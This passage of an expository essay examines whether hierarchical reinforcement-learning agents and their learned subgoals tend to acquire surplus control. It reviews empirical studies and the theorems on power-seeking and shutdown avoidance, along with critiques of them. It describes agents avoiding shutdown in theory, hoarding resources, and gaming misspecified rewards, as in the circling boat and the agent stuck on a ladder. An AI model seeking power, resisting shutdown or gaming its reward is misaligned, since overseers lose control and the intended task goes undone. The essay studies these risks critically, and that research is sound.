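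The same rule tends to shorten options until they are no longer useful. If the upper level always chooses the best option, $V(s)$ is the value of that option, so no option can have a positive advantage. Training can then make options end sooner but never later. For example, if an option is worth 9.995 and the best alternative is worth 10, its advantage is −0.005, and training makes it more likely to end even though switching gains almost nothing. To prevent this, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage, which would raise it to 0.005 in this example.

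According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, training subgoals on task reward alone usually fails because either one option takes over the whole task or the upper level switches options at every step. In both cases the agent has no useful subgoals, so it has none that gain it control. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options trained for reward tend to disappear because the best policy doesn't need them. A fixed skill can even hinder the agent. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

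In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) kept options long by applying a penalty $\eta$ to each switch. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, the average penalty per step is $(1 - \gamma\kappa)\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, that is about $0.11\eta$, compared with the full $\eta$ for an option that always ends after one step. Researchers still draw on option-critic, and *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) sets out the same rule for ending options.

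A long option may therefore exist only because the designer penalized switching between options. Its behavior still depends on the task and may have little to do with control. When Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with two options to play Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent mostly used one option to go up and the other to go down.

### What researchers saw in the subgoals

Directions in a learned vector space have no labels, so Vezhnevets and colleagues had to work out what their manager's directions stood for. For each moment of play in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with deadly traps and few rewards, they looked for the later moment that best matched the manager's direction. Many of the matches were at a ladder and at a key, which another team had earlier picked by hand as subgoals. A single match is weak evidence because some later moment always matches best, but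 repeated matches at the same place are stronger evidence.

In Seaquest, holding one of the manager's directions fixed for a whole episode made the worker swim the submarine up for air. The key and the air both let the agent do more afterwards, so getting either one is a subgoal that gains it control.

HIRO's subgoals are easier to read, but they can't refer to resources. In one task, a block stands in the ant's way, and the ant has to walk around it and push it aside. In another, the ant has to push a block into a chasm and use it as a bridge. HIRO succeeded in 92% of attempts at the first task and 66% at the second. Its manager could only set target positions for the ant's body, so the ant gained a bridge without having "get a bridge" as a subgoal. An overseer who read only the subgoals would not have known that the ant was acquiring a bridge.

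Early in training, HIRO's subgoals may do little to gain the agent resources or control. *SHIRO* (2022) reports that the agent repeatedly searched around its starting position before it learned to reach the goal. A version that also rewarded the agent for varying its choices began to succeed two to four times sooner.

Director gives the clearest view. Hafner and colleagues published pictures of its subgoals in several environments:

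| Environment | What the manager's subgoals showed |
|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Coloured walls along the route, then the reward object |
| 3D maze with an object to collect | The animation that plays after the agent collects the object |
| Pong | A higher score on the scoreboard |
| Crafter | More wood and stone in the inventory, wooden tools, a cave with stone and coal, and a cave or small island to hide in at night |

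The Crafter pictures are weaker evidence than they appear that task reward leads to gathering resources, because the manager may have learned to set wood as a goal for the points it earns, not for its other uses. Crafter usually gives a point the first time the player unlocks each achievement in an episode, and the achievements include collecting wood, collecting stone and making a pickaxe. The inventory display therefore works much like a scoreboard. The Pong pictures suggest this explanation, because a higher score accompanies reward but gives the player no extra control. The animation in the 3D maze also accompanies reward.

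Hiding on an island at night is harder to explain this way, since no achievement rewards reaching one. But monsters reduce the player's health or end the game, so hiding is part of doing the task well.

Each subgoal also describes a whole state, and Hafner and colleagues point out that the manager can't mark which parts matter. A subgoal picture with five pieces of wood might be a request for wood, or a request to be near a cave that happens to have wood in it.

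### Would an agent without subgoals do the same?

We can learn about subgoals from these cases only if we know whether the task required the agent to gain control, whether the agent was rewarded directly for gaining it, and whether an agent without subgoals gained it too.

| Behaviour | Reward pays for it directly? | Task requires it? | Agent without subgoals did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the key in Montezuma's Revenge | Yes | Yes, to open a door | Yes, but later |
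| Collecting wood and stone in Crafter | Yes, once per episode each | Yes, to make tools | Almost certainly |
| Moving a block in the ant tasks | No | Yes | No, it hardly learned the tasks |

In Montezuma's Revenge, Vezhnevets and colleagues compared their feudal agent with a network of about the same size that had no manager. Both agents learned to take the key and open a door in the first room, but the feudal agent did so within 200 million training steps, while the other needed more than 300 million. The feudal agent then explored several more rooms and scored up to 2,600 points, while the other stayed at 400 points until about 900 million steps. The manager seems to have helped the agent learn the game, which includes gaining access to new rooms.

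In Crafter, Director's score matched that of DreamerV2, a similar agent without subgoals, once Hafner and colleagues let Director's worker earn task reward as well. An agent can't score well in Crafter without gathering and crafting, so DreamerV2 must have done a good deal of both. But the scores don't show whether the two agents gathered similar amounts. One might have collected just enough wood for a pickaxe and the other three times as much.

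The game's crafting chain requires much of this gathering, since the player needs wood for a table and a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to mine stone. But the game world alone doesn't explain it, because Ji and colleagues' survival-only agent didn't learn the more complex crafting. The reward therefore explains the wood gathering better than the game world or the hierarchy does.

Only the agents with subgoals moved the blocks usefully in the ant tasks, but this is not evidence for the opposite conclusion. Nachum and colleagues report that the agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress on the tasks in general. It failed to gain control because it failed to learn, so its results don't show what a competent agent without subgoals would do.

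### Subgoals from designers and language models

A designer can also build control into the list of possible subgoals. Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, started from the idea that being able to control parts of the environment is useful for many tasks. In one version of their agent, the manager picks one of 36 patches of the screen every 100 steps, and the worker earns a reward for changing that patch:

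$$r(k) = \eta\, \frac{\text{change in the pixels of patch } k}{\text{change in the pixels of the whole screen}},$$

where both changes are sums of squared differences between one frame and the next, and $\eta$ is a constant. Another version replaces the patches with 32 features that the agent's own network has learned to detect. The worker earns a mixture of this reward and the task reward, while the manager earns only the task reward.

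This is a narrow kind of control. In Montezuma's Revenge, the worker moved its character to the chosen patch and jumped there, which changed many pixels but did not open any doors. With the learned features, the agent collected a key and a sword, and one feature responded only when the agent got the sword. Dilokthanakul and colleagues found the features much harder to interpret than the patches.

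The agent learned Montezuma's Revenge several times faster than the feudal network. Dilokthanakul and colleagues first gave much of the credit to the hierarchy, but in November 2017 they added an update reporting that an ordinary agent with the same mixture of rewards did just as well without a manager. They concluded that the manager's decisions did not contribute much to the result. The faster learning came mostly from the reward for changing things, which works without subgoals.

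An LLM can supply subgoals too. *Words as Beacons* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues, 2024) used three LLMs, now several generations old, to write subgoals for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and balls. Each LLM received the whole grid and listed the objects to go to in order. A reinforcement-learning agent, which saw only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it, earned a small extra reward for reaching each object.

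The LLMs often proposed fetching a key, but this is poor evidence of a tendency to gain control. The prompt called for subgoals about objects and included the statement that "keys are needed to open locked doors", and the levels with keys also had locked doors. On the easier of two levels with a key and a corridor, Llama 3, the best model overall, listed every object correctly 96% of the time. On the hardest maze, it never got a whole list right in 1,000 attempts, although 49% of its individual subgoals were correct.

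Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues counted a subgoal as wrong if it didn't match the best list. They did not separate wrong subgoals that would have gained the agent control, such as fetching a spare key, from harmless mistakes, such as naming the wrong door. A simple test for the first kind would be to add a useless key to the levels without locked doors and count how often the LLM sends the agent to fetch it.

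In another test, the agent earned the extra rewards but could not see the subgoals, and it learned about as well as before. The trained agent could then fetch keys without any list of subgoals. Someone who inspected it for a subgoal generator would find none, because the subgoals had shaped its habits during training and were no longer needed.

### Locking up the boxes

In the best-known example of learned agents securing objects, the agents had no subgoal level. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned 1 point for each step in which they were all out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Agents lost points for straying too far outside the arena, but the rewards did not directly depend on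 the objects. Any agent could lock an object in place, and then only its own team could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

| Episodes of training | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
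| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto an unlocked box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the unused boxes before they build |

These agents learned to take control of objects from their opponents without a manager, a list of subgoals or a reward for control. The hiders can lock a ramp so that it remains available to them but not to the seekers. This resembles the maze in which an agent's POWER was highest when it could shut another agent in.

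By the last stage the hiders were locking boxes that they had no use for themselves. Every unlocked box gave the seekers a way in, so locking the spare ones helped the hiders stay hidden, even though it looks like surplus control. The timing supports this reading. The hiders learned to lock boxes after about 25 million episodes, but they learned to lock all the spare ones only after the seekers began to ride them, more than 350 million episodes later. If training had given the hiders a general preference for control, we would expect them to start sooner. A weak preference might not have shown up, though, because locking a box uses up preparation time, and lone hiders and pairs often didn't have time to lock them all.

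Baker and colleagues also tested whether experience of hide-and-seek helped agents with new tasks. It helped somewhat in two tasks that involved locking boxes, but experienced agents learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused learned ways of perceiving more than learned skills. In another test, the agents had eight boxes and had to put one on each of up to four marked sites, which left at least four spare. The agents' scores on this task don't show whether they locked the spare boxes. Removing the seekers and counting the locked boxes would show whether agents keep locking boxes when it no longer serves a purpose.

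### What a direct measurement would compare

None of these studies scored learned subgoals by empowerment, by POWER or by the resources an agent held beyond its needs. Dilokthanakul and colleagues suggested using empowerment to measure how much control their agents had learned, but left this for future work. The other studies measured success and described some of the subgoals.

One possible score compares a subgoal with other states that the worker could have reached in the same time. If $s_g$ is the state in which the agent achieves the subgoal and $s_1, \ldots, s_K$ are the alternatives, the excess control is

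$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s_g) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathfrak{E}_n(s_k).$$

A positive average would mean that the manager's subgoals give more control than random ones, but it would not by itself show that training favours control. In the two-room building described earlier, the doorway offers more empowerment over three steps than a far corner does. A manager that sends the agent to the doorway therefore gets a high score, even when the goal is in the other room and the agent must go through the doorway to reach it. The informative tasks are those in which the goal is in the agent's own room and the doorway is a detour.

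Comparing how agents gather resources requires an estimate of what the task needs, including a sensible reserve. Suppose an agent has to build a bridge from four planks, and one spare is reasonable because planks sometimes break. After training, an agent with a manager collects nine planks on average, and an equally successful agent without a manager collects eight. The first has four more than it needs and the second has three more, so only one extra plank could be due to the hierarchy. The researchers would have to repeat the training several times to be sure that this difference wasn't chance.

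The two agents should be equally successful, because an agent that can't do the task may gather little through incompetence, as in the ant tasks. Scattering some useless stones among the planks would also help to check for a general habit of picking things up. Collecting a plank should take the agent a little time or reduce its reward. Otherwise the agent has no reason to leave extra planks behind, and a large pile of them would be very weak evidence of what it has learned to favour.

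## Do the theorems on power-seeking predict control-acquiring subgoals?

Researchers have examined learned subgoals in only a few games and simulated tasks, each with its own reward. Another approach is to ignore training and work out mathematically which steps would help with most of the goals an agent might have.

Before there were theorems on power-seeking, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same subgoals useful, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking and acquiring resources. For example, an agent that makes paperclips and an agent that calculates digits of π will both do better if nobody switches them off.

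In his version of the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that certain subgoals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Most of the disagreement is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

### Counting goals at a fork

Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorems about power-seeking. A simple example shows how they work. An agent stands at a fork where the left corridor leads to room A and the right corridor leads to a choice of rooms B, C and D. The agent can't turn back, and it stays for good in whichever room it enters. It is very patient, so the reward in its final room matters far more than any reward along the way.

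Suppose the rewards in the four rooms are 10, 6, 3 and 1, with the 10 in room A. The agent should go left. But if we swap A's reward with that of any other room, it should go right:

| | A | B | C | D | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Left |
| Swap A and B | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| Swap A and C | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | Right |
| Swap A and D | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Right |

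There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the rooms. Six of them put the 10 in room A and 18 put it on the right, so going right is best three times as often as going left. The same is true of any four different numbers. With the uniform random rewards used earlier, going right also gives the agent more POWER, about 3/4 compared with 1/2 on the left.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say that most reward functions favour an action if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative.

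The proof depends on a symmetry. The right branch contains a copy of the left one, a corridor that leads to a room. Swapping the rewards of the matching places turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many favour right as favour left.

When the copy is exact, as it is here, the theorem holds for any discount factor, but the strength of the tendency depends on how patient the agent is. If rewards are independent, an agent that considers only its next step goes each way half the time, because it compares only the two corridors.

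If the right corridor were longer than the left, the branches would no longer match step by step. A theorem by Turner and colleagues covers such cases by comparing only the places where an agent can end up. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time.

The theorem about average reward also covers shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other end states. Avoiding immediate death is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

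However, Turner and colleagues caution that this theorem covers where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. A robot that tends not to stay in one particular spot may still pass through it. Subgoals are steps along the way, so the theorem predicts them only when a step commits the agent to one set of end states and rules out another. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

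### Agents that are not optimal

The result assumes that agents find the best policy, but few trained agents do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result often holds without this assumption. Its theorem applies to any decision procedure with a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function, whose components can be swapped with one another.

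Let $p(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome from a small set $A$, and $p(B \mid \theta)$ the probability that it picks one from a larger set $B$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some fixed swap turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. If $n$ different swaps do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit

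$$\#\{\theta : p(B \mid \theta) > p(A \mid \theta)\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta : p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta)\},$$

where $\#$ counts settings. In the fork example $n$ is 3. An agent that looked for the worst room would also go right three-quarters of the time, because the lowest reward is usually there too. An agent that always goes left, whatever the rewards, isn't retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

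Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which the feudal agent learned to fetch a key. The player starts with five possible actions. Suppose all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. Under most rearrangements of the rewards for the actions themselves, the player picks a fatal one, but under most rearrangements of the rewards for what happens later, it climbs down and lives. An agent therefore tends to preserve its options only if its choices depend on outcomes.

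They then considered an agent that gets a reward for whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, so an agent that could find the best one would leave under most reward functions.

A learning agent also has to discover that the other rooms exist. Suppose its reward depends on which items it holds at the end. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards could not make it go elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

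This fits the ant tasks, where the agent without a hierarchy gained no control because it had hardly learned anything. But Turner and Tadepalli reasoned from the layout of the game and the known abilities of the algorithms, rather than training agents on many rearranged rewards and counting how many left the room.

### Trained agents and the off switch

Training rules out any goal that would have led to different behaviour during training, so it doesn't pick goals from every possible rearrangement. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only the remaining goals, which it calls the training-compatible goal set.

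Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar imagine an agent in an entirely new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Training did not constrain the rewards of the new states, so they can be rearranged freely. Shutting down earns the reward $r_{\text{off}}$ once. If the agent carries on, it can reach some state $s$ with reward $r_s$ and return to it again and again. Let $V$ be the expected number of visits to $s$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. The argument works for every state with $V > 1$:

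1. If shutting down is best, $r_{\text{off}}$ must be at least $r_s V$, and is therefore larger than $r_s$.
2. Swap the two rewards. Going to $s$ is now worth $r_{\text{off}} V$, and shutting down is worth only $r_s$.
3. Carrying on is now better.

If there are $n$ such states, at least $n$ compatible goals favour carrying on for each one that favours shutting down. How large $n$ is depends heavily on how patient the agent is. For a state where the agent can stay put, $V$ is above 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ if the agent can reach it within 22 steps, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ only if it is one step away.

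The model's assumptions favour continuing over shutting down, because the agent can be rewarded only once for shutting down but repeatedly in other states, and no reward is negative. If the agent received a negative reward for every step it continued, shutting down would be much more attractive.

The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. The CoinRun agent learned an unintended goal, but one closely related to what it had seen in training. A random draw would have given it arbitrary preferences among unfamiliar places. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among their simplifying assumptions and call for work on how likely these are to hold.

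*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would strengthen goals that motivate power-seeking, so it does not rely on the random draw. An agent with such a goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, and the high rewards it earned would reinforce the goal. This argument requires an agent that already has broad goals and understands its own supervision, which is much more than the maze and game agents had.

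### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) objects to Bostrom's inference from something being useful for many goals to agents being likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and the attempt might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk.

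Gallow then tests the thesis on its own terms by assuming that an agent's desires are random. Each complete way the world could turn out gets an independent random value. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds no general reason to think the agent is more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival, cognitive enhancement or acquisition of resources.

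Random desires do produce three biases:

- towards acts that leave less to chance;
- towards keeping one's present desires;
- towards acts that allow more choices later.

The bias against acts with random outcomes can be small. Suppose one of three acts has a guaranteed outcome and each of the other two is a coin toss between two outcomes. If the values of all five outcomes are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the guaranteed act is best about 37% of the time, rather than the one third expected without any bias. A coin toss is worth the average of two values, which varies less than a single value and so is less likely to be the highest.

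The bias towards later choices fits the fork example, where the agent goes right because there are more rooms to choose from there. But Gallow points out that having more choices is not the same as surviving or owning more. The bias towards keeping one's desires is also in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

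Gallow's even odds depend on the values of different worlds being independent, and real goals usually have more structure. An agent that wants paperclips values a world with 1,001 of them almost as much as a world with 1,000. A factory improves the agent's prospects across a range of such worlds, so resources are probably more attractive to it than to an agent with Gallow's random desires. But we have to know something about the goal to conclude this, and the thesis was supposed to work without such knowledge.

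In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that some things would help to achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue those things, and that many agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many personal goals, but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not establish the third claim.

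A much weaker claim than that would matter to an overseer of ordinary agents. An agent that takes one password it doesn't need has already pursued surplus control, whether or not it would go on to disempower humanity. But the bank example applies at this scale too. An agent that cares about staying within its permissions may not take the password, even if it would be useful.

### When power cannot be ranked

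Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that lets it bring about everything another option does, and more. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, so that it helps with any goal, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival comes close to meeting the first, weaker condition, because a surviving agent can usually get the same result as its own destruction by doing nothing.

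Most real choices aren't like this, because each option gives up something the other offers. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The proof uses an example that works with as few as three outcomes. With four, one option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6.

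| Agent | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants a lower chance of the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants a higher chance of the one good outcome. Neither option is more powerful in a sense that would let us predict the choice without knowing the kind of agent.

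The difficulty shrinks as an option approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option is better for an expected-utility maximiser, so almost any such agent would have reason to seek absolute power unless it already expected a very good result or would have to give up a lot to get there. The thesis is therefore more predictive for an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power than for one with many rivals.

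Subgoal generators usually propose much smaller gains, and these often involve trade-offs. For example, spending an hour getting a password leaves an hour less for the task. Tarsney's result suggests that we often can't predict from the thesis alone whether an agent will accept such a trade-off.

### What the count says about one agent

The theorems also depend on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Suppose we replace room A in the fork example with a Dreamland of five rooms. The left branch then has five rooms and the right has three. With eight different rewards, going left is best for five-eighths of the ways to assign them to rooms, so under most reward functions the agent does best by entering Dreamland.

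A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep rooms alike and treat them as one. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable but points out that accepting it means giving up the method of counting states. If five states can count as one, we need to know what the agent cares about before we can count them. The theorems still hold as mathematics, but this objection makes them much harder to apply to the real world, which isn't already divided into states.

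Thorstad also doubts that rearranged goals tell us much about any actual agent. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who robs her, but it doesn't follow that the original person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would increase the number of rearrangements that favor crime without making crime much more likely. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is sympathetic to the theorems, accepts that "tends to" describes a range of possible objectives, not any particular agent.

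Alexander Turner, lead author on both papers that proved these theorems, now criticises them sharply. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay on existential risk, Turner (2024) calls the two papers "irrelevant counting arguments". He now thinks that reward in modern training mostly controls how strongly the network's behaviour changes after each attempt, and does not automatically become what the network tries to maximise.

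The essay also quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a network trained to add four-digit numbers. Almost all the functions that fit its training examples get most other sums wrong. If training had picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly have failed on new sums, but it learned to add. We can't predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities, because training strongly favours some of them.

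This seems to me the strongest objection to applying the theorems to learned subgoal generators. It is weaker for planners, because a program that searches for the best plan for whatever goal it receives will go right whenever the best room is on the right, without any training. Turner also still worries about people turning AI models into agents and instructing them to complete large projects.

### From agents to subgoal generators

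In the fork example, every agent that goes right does so because its best room is there. Going right also gives it access to two rooms it doesn't want, but it can't reach its best room any other way. The agents whose best room is A go left, and none of them goes right just to keep more rooms available. The three-to-one count is therefore a count of goals that require going right, and each of those goals requires the control that comes with it.

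The theorems therefore give an overseer reason to expect control-acquiring subgoals across a wide range of goals, but not to expect an agent to seek more control than its particular goal requires. Spare capacity is useful only when something is uncertain, as it was for the truck that bought fuel before its order arrived. The distinction is less clear for a goal with no end point, such as earning as much money as possible, because more resources may always help.

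A subgoal generator trained on many tasks comes closest to matching the theorems, which average over rewards. Suppose it has to propose "go left" or "go right" before it sees the task, and each of the four rooms is the target equally often. Three of the rooms are on the right, so "go right" leaves the target reachable three-quarters of the time, and successful training will favour it. In the other quarter of tasks, going right still gives the agent access to three rooms, but the target isn't one of them.

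If the generator sees the task first, it can go left whenever the target is room A. LLM agents normally see the task first, so training on many tasks doesn't by itself give them a reason to seek control on every one. A habit of seeking control could still carry over between tasks if the generator hadn't learned to tell them apart.

The mix of tasks also matters. If room A is the target in 70% of training tasks and each of the others in 10%, the generator that can't see the task should learn to go left. The theorems weight every rearrangement equally, but designers choose tasks that people want done. Solway and colleagues' set of tasks included every pair of start and goal, which is unusually close to the theorems' assumption and may be one reason doorways did so well there.

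A subgoal generator trained on a single task, such as the feudal manager in Montezuma's Revenge, learns from one scoring system. Turner and Tadepalli's argument is about how often an agent would leave the first room if someone changed that system, not about what this manager learned from it.

Training on one kind of task can still teach an agent to seek things that give access, such as keys. Thorstad mentions an agent that had learned to open chests with keys. In levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The theorems don't explain this behaviour, since it didn't help with the agent's task or with a wide range of other tasks. The agent seems to have learned to value the keys themselves.

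The theorems' main assumptions fit some generators much better than others:

| Assumption | Close match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the best plan, or at least changes course when its goal changes | A planner that minimises cost; a capable LLM that receives a new instruction | A manager early in training |
| Goals are spread evenly over outcomes | Tasks that cover every start and goal on a map | One game's score; the jobs that people usually give an assistant |
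| The agent cares about the distant future | A planner that searches all the way to the final goal | A worker that earns its reward for the next few steps |

A capable LLM agent probably meets the condition about changing course, since a user can redirect it with a sentence, which corresponds to the setting $\theta$. But users don't choose their instructions by shuffling outcomes at random, so to find the share of jobs that call for more access, we would have to look at the jobs instead of counting rearrangements.

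An LLM agent's time horizon also differs from the one in the theorems. Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown concerns agents that collect reward forever, while an LLM agent's job usually ends when it hands in the work. Until then, the agent has a reason to keep running if it can't finish otherwise. After that, having more options doesn't help it unless it has learned a goal that extends beyond the job.

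## Does dividing a task into subgoals add to the tendency or restrain it?

The theorems treat an agent as one decision-maker with one goal, but in a two-level agent, the lower level works towards subgoals set by the upper level. Suppose two robots each have to deliver a parcel. The first has no explicit subgoals, so it picks up a key only if the key helps with the delivery. In the second, the upper level sets the subgoal "have the key", and the lower level earns a reward for having the key even if the parcel never arrives. The second robot may therefore put more effort into getting keys than the delivery justifies. But the upper level chose the key as one step in a larger plan, so it has a reason to stop the lower level from spoiling the rest of that plan.

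### When a means earns its own reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm a small reward for a means can do. Their example has three states:

- the common state, where the agent earns 0 per step;
- the instrumental goal, which the agent has to pass through and where it earns −1 per step;
- the terminal goal, where it earns a large reward $M$ before returning to the common state.

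The agent can move or stay. From the common state, a move succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$, so the agent usually spends a long time there. From the instrumental goal, a move always leads to the terminal goal, but the agent can also stay indefinitely.

The aim is the highest average reward per step. An agent that always moves earns

$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon\,(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon},$$

which is 0.97 if $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The worst possible agent goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

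Now suppose a designer wants to encourage progress and changes the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to $x$. Staying there earns $x$ per step, and always moving earns $\epsilon(M+x)/(1+2\epsilon)$. Staying is better whenever

$$x > \frac{\epsilon M}{1+\epsilon}.$$

With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.99, so a reward of 1, a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal, is enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal for good. The agent then does as badly as possible by the original reward.

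Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version. The value $V_*$ of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there onwards, compared with its average. The instrumental goal has a high value because the terminal goal is only one step away. They consider a faulty reward that mixes some of this value into the true reward $r$:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

For any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the best policy for $\hat r$ earns a true reward of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. In the numerical example, a $\beta$ just over 0.02 is enough.

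The example is this fragile because the agent can't often revisit the high-reward state and can remain in a state that has a high value but a reward well below average. The theorem covers only these three states, though Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in more complex environments with the same two features.

The mixing can happen by accident when an algorithm learns a reward function from people's choices. People often prefer a step because of where it leads. If the algorithm assumes that they are judging only the immediate reward, it will treat the value of a state as its reward. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that was trained on a learned reward function in Montezuma's Revenge and stayed on the top rung of a ladder that led toward the key. Designers have made the same mistake when writing reward functions by hand. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting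 targets along the course kept circling through the same targets and never finished a lap.

These agents got stuck, but sitting on a ladder gave them little control. Rewarding a means leads to control-seeking only if the means is itself a form of control, such as money or access. Marklund and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which people want an agent to shut down, and the reward function gives it some credit for steps towards shutting down. The agent might then keep running so that it can go on taking those steps. They report no agent that behaved this way.

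In these cases, the faulty reward trained the whole agent, so no part of it was still pursuing the real goal. In a two-level agent, by contrast, the upper level usually continues to learn from the task. If the lower level sat on the ladder, the upper level would lose reward and could learn to choose another subgoal, provided it got control back.

### Three batteries or as many as possible

Whether the upper level gets control back depends on how the subgoal ends. Suppose a job needs three batteries. The lower level can collect one every two steps, and it has at most 20 steps.

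| Subgoal | What the lower level does |
|---|---|
| Obtain at least three batteries, then stop | Collects three and returns control after 6 steps |
| Still have at least three working batteries at step 20 | Collects spares in case some fail |
| Have as many batteries as possible | Collects ten and uses all 20 steps |

The second subgoal also requires only three batteries, but collecting spares makes success more likely. If each battery has a 10% chance of failing by step 20, three batteries give a 73% chance of success, four give 95% and five give 99%. Each further spare adds a little, so a lower level with nothing else to gain will keep collecting until its time runs out. The requirement of three limits how many the agent takes only if the subgoal ends once the agent has three.

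A similar change repairs the three-state example. If the agent earned $x$ only on arrival at the instrumental goal and −1 for every further step there, it would have no reason to stay. This wouldn't fix the boat example, because the boat could keep arriving at the same targets. Marklund and colleagues mention a 1999 method by Ng and colleagues that rewards progress without changing which policies are best. It adds reward when the agent gets closer to the goal and subtracts it when the agent moves away, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

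Reusing a skill across tasks can produce a surplus even if the skill's reward is sound. Klissarov and colleagues describe MLSH, a method that trains a set of skills so that a new upper level can quickly learn to use them for any of a range of tasks. As with doorways, this favours skills that help with many tasks. If most tasks need three batteries but some need six, a skill that always fetches six will work for every task but leave three spare on most. An agent that learned each task separately could fetch the right number, as could a two-level agent whose upper level specified how many batteries to fetch.

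### What a considerate cook leaves alone

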